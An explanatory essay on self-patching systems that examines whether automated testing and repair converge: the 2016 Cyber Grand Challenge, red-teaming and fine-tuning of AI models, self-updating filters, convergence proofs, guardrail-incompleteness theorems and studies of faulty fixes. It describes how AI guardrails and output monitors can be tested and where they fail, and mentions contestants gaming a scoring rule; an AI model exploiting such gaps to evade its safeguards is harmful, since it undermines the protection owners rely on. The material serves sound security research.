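# Self-patching systems: do defences stay valid when a system tests and repairs itself?

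## What does a self-patching system do, and why does each repair put earlier tests in doubt?

A self-patching system is a computer system that tests itself with attacks, changes itself in response to the ones that work, and repeats, with little or no human work each time. It can be an ordinary program that receives new code, an AI model that goes through more training, or a filter that adds rules to its own list. Such systems are attractive because they are fast. Usually, specialists search for vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker make a system do what it should not), other people write the repairs, and months can pass between finding a flaw and repairing it.

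A test result describes the version of the system that was tested, and each repair changes that version. If a system repairs itself every hour, last week's results describe a version that nobody runs any more. Most of those results may still hold, but which ones? And does a system that keeps repairing itself end up with a stable defence, hover around a steady number of flaws, or never settle?

The idea is older than today's AI. DARPA's *Self-Adaptive Software* (1997), a call for proposals from the US Department of Defense's research agency, described software that evaluates its own behaviour and changes that behaviour when the software falls short of its purpose. Kephart and Chess (2003), at IBM, described "autonomic computing", in which systems manage themselves once administrators set high-level objectives. White, Hanson and colleagues, in *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing*,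 included self-healing and self-protection among the properties they wanted from such systems. Petrovska, Erjiage and Kugele (2025), in *Defining Self-adaptive Systems*, reviewed the later literature and found no agreed definition. Self-patching systems are the part of this field in which a successful attack triggers the change.

The best-known trial of the idea is DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, in which machines attacked one another and patched themselves at the same time, with no human help. According to DARPA's *CGC*, more than 100 teams entered and seven reached the final, in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The winner was Mayhem, a machine built by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure (DARPA, 2016). A successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025. Its entrants worked on real open-source software, whereas those of 2016 had worked on programs written for the contest (*SoK*, 2026). In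 *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier imagine "continuous discovery/continuous repair" as a routine stage of software production. They call this speculation and list the correctness of automatic patches among the open questions.

### One round in three kinds of system

A round is one pass of testing, repair, checking and release. The 2016 final shows all four steps applied to programs. Each machine received compiled programs, each with a vulnerability that the organisers had planted. Testing meant searching for an input that made the program crash or leak data. Mechanical Phish, which came third, combined two techniques for this, which its builders, Team Shellphish, explain in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017). Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see which ones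 break it. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and solves for the values that reach a given point in the code. When it found a crash, the machine tried to build an exploit, a working attack that uses the vulnerability. It also wrote a replacement program.

Checking and release went through the organisers. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, set out the terms. A replacement went live only after a round of downtime, during which the service scored nothing and rivals could download the new program to look for whatever flaws remained. In every round the score for a program was the product of three numbers:

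- availability, from 0 to 1, for a program that still worked and had not slowed down
- security, which was 2 if no rival broke in and 1 if any did
- evaluation, from 1 to 2, depending on how many rivals the machine itself broke into

The score includes availability because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. The final had 96 of these scoring rounds, and eWeek reported that the machines produced 421 replacement programs in total.

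For an AI model, the attacks are mostly text. In a process called red-teaming, a second model writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and a judge marks which ones succeeded. The repair is fine-tuning, which is further training that teaches the first model to refuse those prompts. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, name two published methods that alternate attack and fine-tuning in this way, MART and rainbow teaming. Release means putting the new weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into service. An engineer can see which lines a code patch changed, but nobody can tell from a model's new weights which answers have changed, so checking them means asking the model again.

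A filter stands between the user and the model and blocks whatever its rules match. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) describes a filter that writes its own rules. When a judge model detects a harmful answer, a second model drafts a rule to stop similar requests, and the rule takes effect once the software confirms that it has the right format. That check is weak, because a correctly formatted rule can still miss the attack that prompted it or cause over-refusal, the rejection of legitimate requests.

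Majumdar and Chavan supply a notation that fits all three kinds of system. Call $X_t$ the attack surface at round $t$: all the attacks that the system, as it now stands, allows someone to try. Call $D_t$ the set of covered attacks, those against which the current defence works. What remains is

$$V_t = X_t \setminus D_t,$$

the attacks that are possible and still succeed. A round goes well if the repair brings the attacks that testing found into the covered set, and if nothing already in that set falls out. The property that nothing falls out is retention, written $D_t \subseteq D_{t+1}$. The notation makes it easy to see that $V_t$ can grow for two unrelated reasons. The defence may lose an attack that it used to cover, or the surface may gain one. Letting a model read longer inputs, or giving it a new tool, adds attacks that no earlier test could have contained.

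### What a test result is a claim about

A system that "passed its security tests" is one where a particular version, in a given setting, withstood a particular attacker with a given budget.

A test's result can depend on the setting in which it is run. In a 2016 competition, one team added a decoy to most of its replacement programs, a simple flaw that common analysis tools could easily find. Nothing could reach the flaw on the competition hardware, which handled one processor instruction differently. Several opponents wrote exploits for it, none of which could have worked there. The opposite mistake, when the test environment hides a flaw that the live system exposes, is more harmful. Majumdar and Chavan describe this problem in AI, where an instruction that is harmless in a plain conversation can do damage once the model has a tool to carry it out.

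Price and colleagues treat security as relative to the attacks that somebody has tried, because no technique can list every exploitable flaw in a program. Their own contest supports this view. The organisers had planted a flaw that they could exploit in each of the 82 sets of programs, yet the competing machines proved only 20 sets vulnerable. Patches may account for some of the gap, though every team started with the original, flawed version. For the other 62 sets, the lack of a proven exploit after hours of automated attack meant mainly that these seven machines had not found one.

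The number of attempts matters a great deal when testing AI systems, because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. If an attack works once in 100 attempts, a tester who makes 50 attempts has about a 60% chance of never seeing it succeed, while an attacker who makes a thousand will almost certainly get through. The attack success rate, the figure usually reported, therefore needs a stated denominator. In this example it is 1% of attempts, but practically 100% of test cases if each case allows a thousand attempts. Retests after a repair have the same weakness. Majumdar and Chavan point out that one successful retest of a randomised system establishes very little, and that anyone claiming a repair has to specify an acceptable failure probability and the evidence for it.

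They also propose that testers record, for each failure, the input and its context, the response, the criterion that made it a failure, and the versions of the system and its defence. A self-patching system changes those versions by design.

### How a result goes out of date

A fix may be too narrow, stopping the reported attack but not a variant, which is a different attack that uses the same underlying weakness. For example, a filter that blocks one malicious prompt may let a paraphrase through. Replaying the old attack won't reveal this. With programs, replay is even less informative, because an exploit tends to depend on incidental details of its target. When a saved exploit fails against a new version, the flaw may be gone, or the details may have changed while the flaw remained. The organisers of the 2016 final had ready-made exploits for the planted flaws but didn't use them for scoring,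 because they expected those exploits to stop working once the machines had replaced the programs. Team Shellphish also notes how easily a simple patch breaks an exploit.

Fixes also break things. A regression is a fault that a change introduces, including the return of a flaw that somebody had already fixed. When Team Shellphish tried its patching method on the programs from the qualifying event, the chance that a patch would break a program or slow it too much was under 2%, so the team stopped testing patches for function and speed. In the final, its machine had to withdraw 17 of 78 patches (22%), 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they slowed it down. The earlier figure was presumably right for the programs that the team had tested, but the final used different programs.

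The team recalculated that its machine would have scored 267,065 points instead of 254,452, and finished second instead of third, if it had never patched anything. Much of that difference arose because the contest rules imposed a round of downtime for each patch and because few programs were exploited, so the result is a weak argument against patching elsewhere. But it does mean that deciding whether to patch requires some estimate of the harm the patch itself will do.

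Regressions are harder to spot in a retrained model because the latest repair can damage answers unrelated to it. Majumdar and Chavan cite work by Qi and colleagues in which later fine-tuning disrupted a model's safety training.

A repair can also reveal the flaw it fixes, because anyone who has both the old and new versions can compare them. Attackers do derive exploits from published patches in this way, which they can use against users who have not updated yet, or against everyone if the repair is incomplete. The 2016 rules allowed the same comparison by letting rivals download every patched program. Price and colleagues found no evidence that any team exploited a flaw that another team's patch had added by accident, but there may have been many such flaws that nobody looked for. Teams could booby-trap their patched programs against analysis tools, so Team Shellphish did not dare to run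 its heavier analysis on them, and it knew of no other team that did.

A repair process that works against a fixed set of attacks may become fitted to that set, doing well on the test but badly against other attacks. Testers therefore want a held-out test made of attacks that the repair process never saw. In the crudest case, the system blocks every request, which passes any test made only of attacks. Majumdar and Chavan's remedy is to keep a growing list of attacks that every new version must block and a list of harmless requests that it must let through.

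Teams in the 2016 contest found a more inventive way to fit their systems to the scoring. The organisers wanted machines to correct particular flaws instead of wrapping whole programs in general-purpose protection, so they penalised extra memory and computing time. Many of the programs were so small that the penalty would have been too harsh, so the organisers padded them with unneeded data and a pointless calculation. Teams could discover this padding during the practice phase. They removed it and used the memory and time they saved for the general-purpose protection that the organisers had meant to discourage.

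A test result can become outdated even if the system is never repaired. An adaptive attacker studies the current defence and designs the next attack against it, and attackers in general acquire better tools. According to the essay on Schneier on Security, the AI agents of 2025 are well beyond the machines of 2016, and the seven finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. A program that withstood every machine in 2016 may have the same code today, but that result is now weaker evidence that it is secure.

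Small risks from individual patches add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each patch independently has a 5% chance of adding a flaw. The chance that 20 patches add none is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. After 100 patches it is about 0.6%. Patching can still be worthwhile, because if each patch also removes a flaw, 20 patches remove 20 flaws and add one, on average. But the owner can no longer assume that the system is as clean as the last full test found it. If a check catches four out of five new flaws before release, the chance per patch falls to 1%, and the chance of 20 clean patches rises to about 82%. Independence is a doubtful assumption, since bad patches probably cluster in the parts of a system that nobody understands well. At the same average rate, clustering would make a clean run of 20 more likely, but the bad runs would be worse.

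### Four things that "converge" can mean

People use "converge" for at least four different outcomes of repeated testing and repair, and a system can reach one of them without reaching the others.

The most demanding of these is that no attack is left. In the notation above, $V_t$ is empty and stays empty as long as retention holds and the attack surface does not grow. Most people imagine a finished defence this way, but the idea makes sense only relative to a definite list of possible attacks.

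Eventual coverage is weaker. It requires only that, for each attack, there is some round after which the defence always stops it. The two properties are equivalent on a finite attack surface with retention, but Majumdar and Chavan show how they differ when the list of attacks is infinite. In their example, the attacks are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the defence covers one more in each round without ever losing any. Attack 1,000 fails from round 1,000 onwards, and every other attack is eventually stopped too, yet infinitely many attacks still work in every round. Knowing that an attack will be stopped in some later round is little comfort to someone who relies on the system today and is hit by it.

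Many practitioners would settle for attacks that keep getting harder, with each new success taking more hours, computing or attempts than the last. This standard allows for flaws that nobody will ever remove. But the effort required can keep rising forever and still stay below what an attacker can manage, so it matters whether it rises without limit. The effort also depends on who is attacking. If the system's own tester takes longer and longer to find anything, the system may have become hard to attack, or that tester may only have run out of methods to try.

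Deterrence, finally, means that attacking no longer pays. Majumdar and Chavan model it as a race in which attacker and defender both search for the same vulnerability. The defender finds such flaws at rate $m$ before anyone has used them, and repairs them at rate $\mu$ after a break-in. The attacker gains $v$ for each unit of time that an exploit stays usable, pays $c_A$ per unit of search effort, and finds flaws at rate $r$ per unit of effort. An attacker who knows all this will stay away when

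$$m\mu \ge \frac{vr}{c_A}.$$

With the paper's illustrative values ($v = 4$, $r = c_A = 1$), the threshold is 4. If the defender's rates are $m = \mu = 1$, their product is below the threshold, and the attacker attacks and succeeds half the time. If the defender doubles both rates, the product reaches 4 and the attacker's best choice is to make no effort. Nobody has fitted these numbers to real attacks, and an attacker who wants to cause damage for its own sake may weigh gains and losses differently. Deterrence also leaves the vulnerability in place. If the system starts to handle something more valuable, $v$ rises and the attacker may return even if nobody has changed the code.

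## When must repeated testing and repair end in full protection?

Under some conditions, testing and repair are certain to reach a point where no attack works. Majumdar and Chavan prove this for an attack surface $X$ that never changes and contains a finite number of attacks, $N$. As before, $D_t$ is the set of covered attacks at round $t$, and $V_t = X \setminus D_t$ is the set of attacks that are still open. In each round the testing process reports a set of attacks, which may be empty. The proof needs three conditions:

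- Discovery: in every round, whatever happened earlier, testing has a chance of at least $\epsilon$ of finding any given open attack, where $\epsilon$ is a fixed number above zero.
- Repair: when testing finds an open attack, the defence covers it by the next round.
- Retention: the defence never stops covering an attack that it has covered.

The proof follows a single attack. As long as the attack is open, its chance of surviving the next round is at most $1-\epsilon$. Once the defence covers it, retention keeps it covered. So the chance that it is still open after $t$ rounds is at most $(1-\epsilon)^t$. The chance that at least one of the $N$ attacks is open can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances. If $T$ is the first round at which $V_t$ is empty, then

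$$P(T > t) \le N(1-\epsilon)^t.$$

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the process finishes with probability 1. The rounds need not be independent, and the tester may favour some attacks over others, as long as no open attack falls below the floor of $\epsilon$. Majumdar and Chavan also checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. This rules out errors in the reasoning, but a real system may still fail to meet the conditions.

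Take 1,000 attacks, a discovery chance of 1% per round and a required confidence of 95%. The authors replace $(1-\epsilon)^t$ with the slightly larger $e^{-\epsilon t}$, which is easier to solve, and get

$$t \ge \frac{\ln(N/0.05)}{\epsilon} = \frac{\ln 20{,}000}{0.01} \approx 990.3,$$

or 991 rounds. (The original bound gives 986.) They also state a simple ceiling of $N/\epsilon$ on the average finishing time, which here is 100,000 rounds and far too loose to plan with. Adding up the bound on $P(T>t)$ round by round, without simplifying it further, gives an average of at most about 787.

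The number of attacks matters much less than the chance of finding them. Increasing the number of attacks from 1,000 to a million raises the 991 rounds to only 1,682, because $N$ is inside a logarithm. Lowering the discovery chance from 1% to 0.1% raises the 991 rounds to 9,904. Since $\epsilon$ has to hold for every open attack, the attack that the tester is worst at finding determines the guarantee. An automated tester that writes prompts only in English has zero chance of finding an attack that works only in Swahili, however many rounds it runs.

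The result still holds if some repairs fail, as long as the failed repairs leave earlier protection intact. If each find leads to a successful repair with a chance of at least $r$, given everything that happened before, the same proof works with $\epsilon r$ in place of $\epsilon$. When half of all repairs fail, the number of rounds rises from 991 to 1,981.

The discovery condition is hard to meet when there are very many open attacks. If every open attack has at least a 1% chance of turning up in a round, the tester must on average find at least 1% of all open attacks in that round. With 1,000 open attacks that is ten finds, which seems feasible. But the number of attacks is far larger if every harmful prompt counts as a separate one. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the number of possible 100-token prompts has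 470 digits. Even if only a minute share of them do harm, no tester could report 1% of that share in a round. So $\epsilon$ must be far below 0.01 when each prompt is its own attack, and having $N$ inside a logarithm doesn't help much.

A system whose answers vary can have full protection in the theorem's terms and still be breached, because Majumdar and Chavan allow an attack to count as covered once its chance of success is below a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 1% and each of 1,000 covered attacks is just under it, an attacker who tries each attack once, with independent results, has a better than 99.9% chance of getting through at least once.

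### Repairs that cover whole families

The prospects for full protection look much better if one repair can stop many attacks. Majumdar and Chavan group attacks into "patch regions", each made up of attacks that the same repair would stop. They compare two cases in which the tester picks one of 1,000 attacks at random in each round, with repeats allowed.

In one case each repair covers only the attack that the tester picked. When $k$ attacks are still open, the chance of picking one of them is $k/1000$, so the next new find takes $1000/k$ rounds on average. The first find takes one round, and the last takes 1,000. Adding up all the waits gives

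$$1000\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{1000}\right) \approx 7{,}485 \text{ rounds}.$$

The last ten attacks alone account for 2,929 of these.

In the other case, the attacks form ten families of 100, and finding any attack leads to a repair that covers its whole family. The sum now has ten terms, $10(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{10})$, and comes to about 29 rounds.

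This large gain depends on the families being equally easy to hit. If nine families instead have 111 members each and the tenth has one, ten repairs are still enough, but the tester needs 1,000 rounds on average just to hit the single attack in the tenth family. Majumdar and Chavan's general bound on the average finishing time is the sum of $1/\eta_i$ over all families, where $\eta_i$ is the minimum chance per round of finding an open member of family $i$. One family that the tester rarely hits can therefore account for most of the total. Even a large family can have this effect if the tester rarely produces attacks of its kind.

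The benefit also depends on the kind of repair. A filter rule that matches one exact phrase stops only the few attacks that use that phrase, while a rule that a person must approve every payment stops every attack that would have caused an unapproved payment, however it is worded.

### A surface that keeps growing

A system that accepts longer inputs is open to attacks that did not fit before. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a series of finite surfaces, each containing the previous one and allowing longer inputs. Each attack has its own discovery floor, starting in the round when the attack becomes possible. With repair and retention as before, each attack has zero probability of staying open forever. Because the attacks can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends, these zero probabilities add up to zero, so with probability 1 every attack is eventually covered for good.

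It also follows that the defence will eventually cover every attack up to any fixed length limit. But an owner who keeps raising the limit may never have full protection.

As an example that is not in the paper, suppose 10 new attacks become possible in each round, and the tester has a 1% chance per round of finding each open one. An attack then stays open for 100 rounds on average, so the number of open attacks settles at about $10 \times 100 = 1{,}000$, even though discovery, repair and retention all hold perfectly and no attack lasts for ever. An attacker who knows only one method will eventually find it blocked, but an adaptive attacker can always look for one that currently works. Real surfaces can grow much faster, since raising the length limit by one token multiplies the number of maximum-length texts by the vocabulary size.

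### Discovery chances that shrink

The chance of finding an attack may fall over time, perhaps because the attacks that remain are the difficult ones or because the owner spends less on testing. Majumdar and Chavan show that a constant floor isn't necessary. Let $q_t$ be the minimum chance that the process finds and repairs a given open attack in round $t$. The chance that the attack is still open after $n$ rounds is at most

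$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-q_t) \le \exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{n} q_t\right).$$

A flaw's chance of survival falls to zero if the sum of its discovery chances grows without limit. Those chances may therefore shrink, but not so fast that their sum stays finite.

Suppose the chance of finding the attack is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. The sum of these chances grows without limit, and the chance that the attack is still open after $n$ rounds is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\cdots = 1/(n+1)$, which goes to zero. Now suppose the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. They add up to only about 0.64, and the attack has a 50% chance of never being found. In both cases testing never stops, and the chance of finding the attack in a single round tends to zero.

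With the better sequence, the tester will eventually find the attack with probability 1, but the average wait is infinite because very long waits are just common enough to dominate the average. The tester may therefore find the attack too late to help the system's owner.

Most organisations have several ways of finding attacks, such as automated tests, human red teams and reports of real incidents. If an organisation uses one method per round, the chance of finding a particular attack is the average of the methods' chances, weighted by how often it uses each. A capable method therefore also has to be used often enough. Suppose only the human red team could find a certain attack, and the organisation calls the team in less and less often. The team's contribution to the chance of finding the attack, added up over all rounds, may then be finite, and the attack may never be found. For each attack,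 at least one method's total contribution has to grow without limit, though it can be a different method for different attacks. Incident reports count towards this total too, but they arrive only after an attack has done harm.

### Can a fixed set of rules be complete?

These results seem to conflict with a theorem about AI guardrails, the rules and filters that restrict what a model will accept or produce. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every harmful prompt. He adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

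Vassilev models a guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof of it. He then constructs true statements that the checker can never accept:

1. The set of forbidden prompts is infinite, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer prompt that is still forbidden.
2. Choose a number $n$ and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$". Only finitely many programs have length $n$ or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
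3. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts this statement for some $x$, and then outputs that $x$. The program has to contain the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ binary digits, plus a fixed amount of code. If $n$ is large enough, the whole program is shorter than $n$.
4. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than $n$ would have output $x$, and the statement about $x$ would be false. A checker that accepts only true statements can't have accepted it. So the search never succeeds, and the checker can't verify any of these true statements.

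Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The statements that the checker cannot verify are about the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without that information. For example, a filter that blocks every request stops every forbidden prompt without proving anything.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on Vassilev's argument and states it more clearly, which makes the gap easier to see. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Hasan considers a fixed verifier that proves only true statements, and shows that for large enough $n$ it can never prove that a behaviour both complies with the policy and has complexity above $n$. Hasan infers that no such verifier can certify all compliant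 behaviour of high complexity. But the verifier may fail only because it cannot prove the part about complexity. If the policy is that every answer must begin with a standard warning, a simple program can certify any answer that complies, however complex the rest is.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a guard that inspects a model's outputs, blocking every forbidden one and passing every permitted one. They prove that if the model can produce any finite text, such a guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always reaches the correct verdict in finite time. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would perform a harmful action when run is undecidable, because a general method for enforcing it would also determine whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can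 do. Under an undecidable policy, every guard that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

Even where no perfect guard exists, an owner can have complete protection by accepting some over-refusal. Majumdar and Chavan's coverage theorem has no term for over-refusal, so a defence that blocked everything after the first report would meet the repair and retention conditions and finish in one round.

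Amer and colleagues note that their result doesn't set a minimum average error. For any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks everything forbidden and only rarely blocks anything permitted, but low average error doesn't protect against an attacker who looks for the exceptions. A perfect monitor is also possible if the forbidden thing is an action that the monitor can always detect and stop, such as a call to a particular tool. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guard exists in principle because the number of possible outputs is finite. However, if the policy is undecidable without a length limit, no single algorithm can construct such a guard for every limit, and the guard may require too much computation to be practical.

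The last point matters for real AI systems because their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is finite. Vassilev has a separate theorem for these systems, but it doesn't show that every filter misses a harmful prompt in a finite window. The unverifiable statements are again about program length, and in one of the proof's two cases the statement is false, so the checker is right to reject it. Vassilev is more persuasive when he observes that context windows are now too large for anyone to test every text that fits in one.

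Majumdar and Chavan take Vassilev's result as a proof that every fixed defence misses some attack, but reply that defences can change. Even if every defence misses some attack, each attack can still be stopped by some later defence, because the missed attack can differ from one defence to the next, as in their example of the numbered attacks.

On a finite surface with retention, the two claims can't both hold. Suppose that the defence covers every attack by some round. Since there are finitely many attacks, one of those rounds is the last, and the defence is complete from then on. If every defence that the process could produce missed something on that surface, either some attack would stay open for ever or retention would fail. The paper recommends that anyone who makes either claim specify the set of attacks and the class of defences. For example, an incompleteness result for all possible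 prompts doesn't prevent full coverage of a limited test set, and a new kind of defence may escape a limit that applied to the old kind.

The two sides are close in practice. In his paper, Vassilev recommends searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the policy to cover them. NIST, the US standards institute where he works, presented the paper as support for continuous monitoring and updating when it announced the journal publication in June 2026. In that announcement, Vassilev compares guardrails to the axioms of mathematics, where adding more statements leaves you "back to where you started". But he also advises constant red-teaming, continuous updates and preparation for quick recovery. He says he wants finding new exploits to cost more than attackers can afford. This is deterrence rather than full coverage, and Majumdar and Chavan treat it separately as an investment game. Buono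 (2026), an independent researcher, claims in the draft *A Non-Formulable Theorem* an incompleteness result for all sufficiently expressive finite systems of rules, which would include every updated version of a defence. That result would not rule out eventual coverage either, as long as the gap keeps moving from one version to the next.

### When the defence loses what it covered

The conditions of the coverage theorem matter more in practice than the dispute over incompleteness. Majumdar and Chavan call these conditions a perfect scenario and leave imperfect retention to future work. The two calculations below are simple illustrations that do not come from their paper.

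Suppose the process finds and repairs each open attack with a chance of $\epsilon$ per round, as before, but the defence also loses each covered attack with a chance of $\lambda$ per round. If $u_t$ is the open share of the surface, then on average

$$u_{t+1} = (1-\epsilon)u_t + \lambda(1-u_t).$$

The share stops changing when repairs balance losses, that is, when $\epsilon u = \lambda(1-u)$. This gives

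$$u^* = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, the open share settles near 9%, or about 91 of 1,000 attacks. At that level, the process closes an average of 0.9 attacks per round while 0.9 others reopen. With perfect retention, the same tester had at least a 95% chance of leaving no open attack after 991 rounds. With this loss rate, the open share is practically at 9% by then, and further rounds don't reduce it.

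The share of attacks left open depends on how the rate of loss, $\lambda$, compares with the rate of discovery, $\epsilon$. If the system loses one covered attack in a thousand per round, doubling $\epsilon$ to 0.02 lowers the open share to 4.8%. To have fewer than one open attack in 1,000 on average with $\epsilon$ still at 0.01, the owner would need to keep $\lambda$ below about 0.00001, or one loss per 100,000 covered attacks in each round. Better testing for new attacks raises $\epsilon$. Checking old attacks before each release lowers $\lambda$, because the owner can withdraw an update that has undone earlier protection.

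The open share would remain above zero even if $\lambda$ were tiny. Chance might occasionally leave no attack open, but only until the next loss. If the loss rate is constant and above zero, the process never converges in the strict sense that $V_t$ becomes empty and stays empty. It does converge in a weaker sense, because the open share settles at a level that the owner can estimate and may be able to accept.

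### When new flaws arrive and fixes add more

In that calculation, the defence loses protection at the same rate whether or not anyone makes repairs. This assumption might suit an AI model whose owner retrains it every round. For a program under development, it is more natural to count flaws, some introduced by new code and others by fixes.

Suppose $a$ new flaws arrive each month, each open flaw has a chance $r$ of being fixed in a month, and each fix adds $q$ new flaws on average. If $S$ is the number of open flaws, the average change in a month is

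$$\Delta S = a - rS + qrS = a - r(1-q)S.$$

When $q$ is below 1, the number settles at

$$S^* = \frac{a}{r(1-q)}.$$

With $a = 10$, $r = 0.2$ and $q = 0.1$, the number of flaws settles at about 56. Developers then make about 11.1 fixes a month, which offset the 10 flaws that came with new code and the 1.1 that came with the fixes. Even if every fix were perfect, the number would settle at 50, because each flaw waits five months on average for its repair. Bad fixes therefore add only about six flaws at this value of $q$.

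Flaws introduced by fixes become a large part of the total as $q$ approaches 1. The number of open flaws settles at 100 when $q = 0.5$ and at 500 when $q = 0.9$. When $q = 1$, each fix replaces one flaw with another, and the total grows by 10 a month without end. When $q$ is above 1, repair adds more flaws than it removes, and faster repair makes the total grow faster. With $q = 1.2$, the fixes alone increase the number of flaws by 4% a month when $r = 0.2$ and by 8% when $r = 0.4$.

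If no new flaws arrived from outside ($a = 0$), the number of flaws would shrink towards zero for any $q$ below 1. Imperfect fixes would slow the process but not stop it, which is the closest this model comes to the coverage theorem. A program that keeps gaining features has an $a$ above zero, so its owner can reduce the number of flaws but not eliminate them.

Speed is the main attraction of a self-patching system. According to the formula, doubling $r$ from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the settled number from 56 to 28, as long as $q$ stays at 0.1. But $q$ may rise if faster repair leaves less time for checking. If it rose to 0.55, the settled number would be back at 56, because $0.4 \times 0.45$ equals $0.2 \times 0.9$. Developers would then be making twice as many fixes each month without lowering the settled number.

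## How often do software fixes fail or open a new hole?

The steady number of flaws in the last calculation depended on $q$, the average number of new flaws that each fix adds. Studies of real repairs count bad fixes and seldom report $q$. An incomplete fix, which leaves a variant open, lowers the repair rate $r$. A regressive fix, which adds a new fault, raises $q$ only if an attacker can use that fault. Published rates of bad fixes differ widely, largely because studies count different things.

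### Fixes written by people

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined fixes for post-release bugs in large operating systems, including Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and had affected users. The rate rose to 39% for concurrency bugs, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another. Unfamiliarity with the code seems to have contributed, since developers who had never touched the relevant source files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes.

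Yin and colleagues studied bugs in general, and most bugs are not vulnerabilities. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, looked only at security fixes. They used the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of known flaws, to trace 4,080 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. To find bad fixes, they searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same vulnerability or the original fix. About 22% of the vulnerabilities had more than one change. In about a third of those cases, the developers made all the changes within 24 hours, and Li and Paxson treated them as a single repair.

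That left 440 vulnerabilities, or 14.2% of the total. Li and Paxson picked 50 of these at random and read the changes by hand. The original fix was incomplete in 26 cases and had introduced a new error in 17, including four with both problems. In the other 11, the later changes were harmless, such as added documentation. Extrapolating to the whole collection, they estimated that about 7% of security fixes are incomplete and about 5% introduce a new error. By the same arithmetic, about 11% have at least one of the two problems. With a sample of 50, sampling error alone means the 7% could be anything from about 5% to 9%.

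The real rates are probably higher, because the method detects a bad fix only if somebody noticed the problem, corrected it and referred to the earlier change. A fix with an unnoticed flaw counts as successful. Incomplete fixes also take longer to come to light. In the sample, the median time to the next fix was 181.5 days after an incomplete fix and 33 days after a regressive one, presumably because users complain about a broken feature, while a partly closed hole causes no trouble until someone attacks it.

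Some incomplete fixes are catalogued as separate vulnerabilities, so a count of known vulnerabilities includes some left over from earlier ones. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists three in widely used Python software, namely the PyYAML library, the image library Pillow and the web framework Django. In PyYAML, the remaining hole let attackers run their own code.

Attackers often exploit flaws that earlier patches left behind. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero security team, reviewed the 18 zero-days that defenders had caught attackers using between January and mid-June 2022. At least nine were variants of previously patched flaws, and four of those nine were variants of zero-days from 2021.

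Stone traced several of them to particular mistakes. In a Windows case and a case in Chromium, the code base behind Google Chrome, developers blocked the route that the sample exploit took but left the underlying fault in place, and attackers reached it by another route. In an iOS case, the fix checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. The first fix for the 2022 attack on the Chromium flaw was incomplete too.

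In two other cases, a flaw was fixed but later came back. One was in Apple's Safari browser. Developers fixed it in 2013 and reintroduced it in 2016, and it turned up in a real attack in 2022 (Stone, 2022). A test that replayed the 2013 attack on each new version might have caught the flaw's return in 2016.

Stone put the share of variants at 25% for the zero-days of 2020. For the whole of 2022, it was more than 40% of 41 zero-days, according to The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities*. These figures are compatible with Li and Paxson's 7%, because Li and Paxson estimate how many fixes are incomplete, while Stone counts how many attacks use an earlier flaw. A small share of incomplete fixes can account for a large share of attacks if attackers prefer to start from a flaw that somebody else has already explained. Variants may also be easier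 for defenders to recognise than new attacks, which would push Stone's percentages up.

Zhu and Böhme (2021) found an even higher figure in *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*. Of some 23,000 bugs reported by OSS-Fuzz, a service that continually fuzzes open-source projects, 77% were regressions, meaning bugs for which the researchers could identify the code change responsible. The share rose from 20% for a project's first reported bug to 92% after a few hundred reports, by which time the fuzzer had found most of the old bugs. The 77% includes bugs introduced by new features and tidying up as well as by repairs, so it is not the share of fixes that go wrong. It does mean that recently changed code, including repairs, deserves the most testing.

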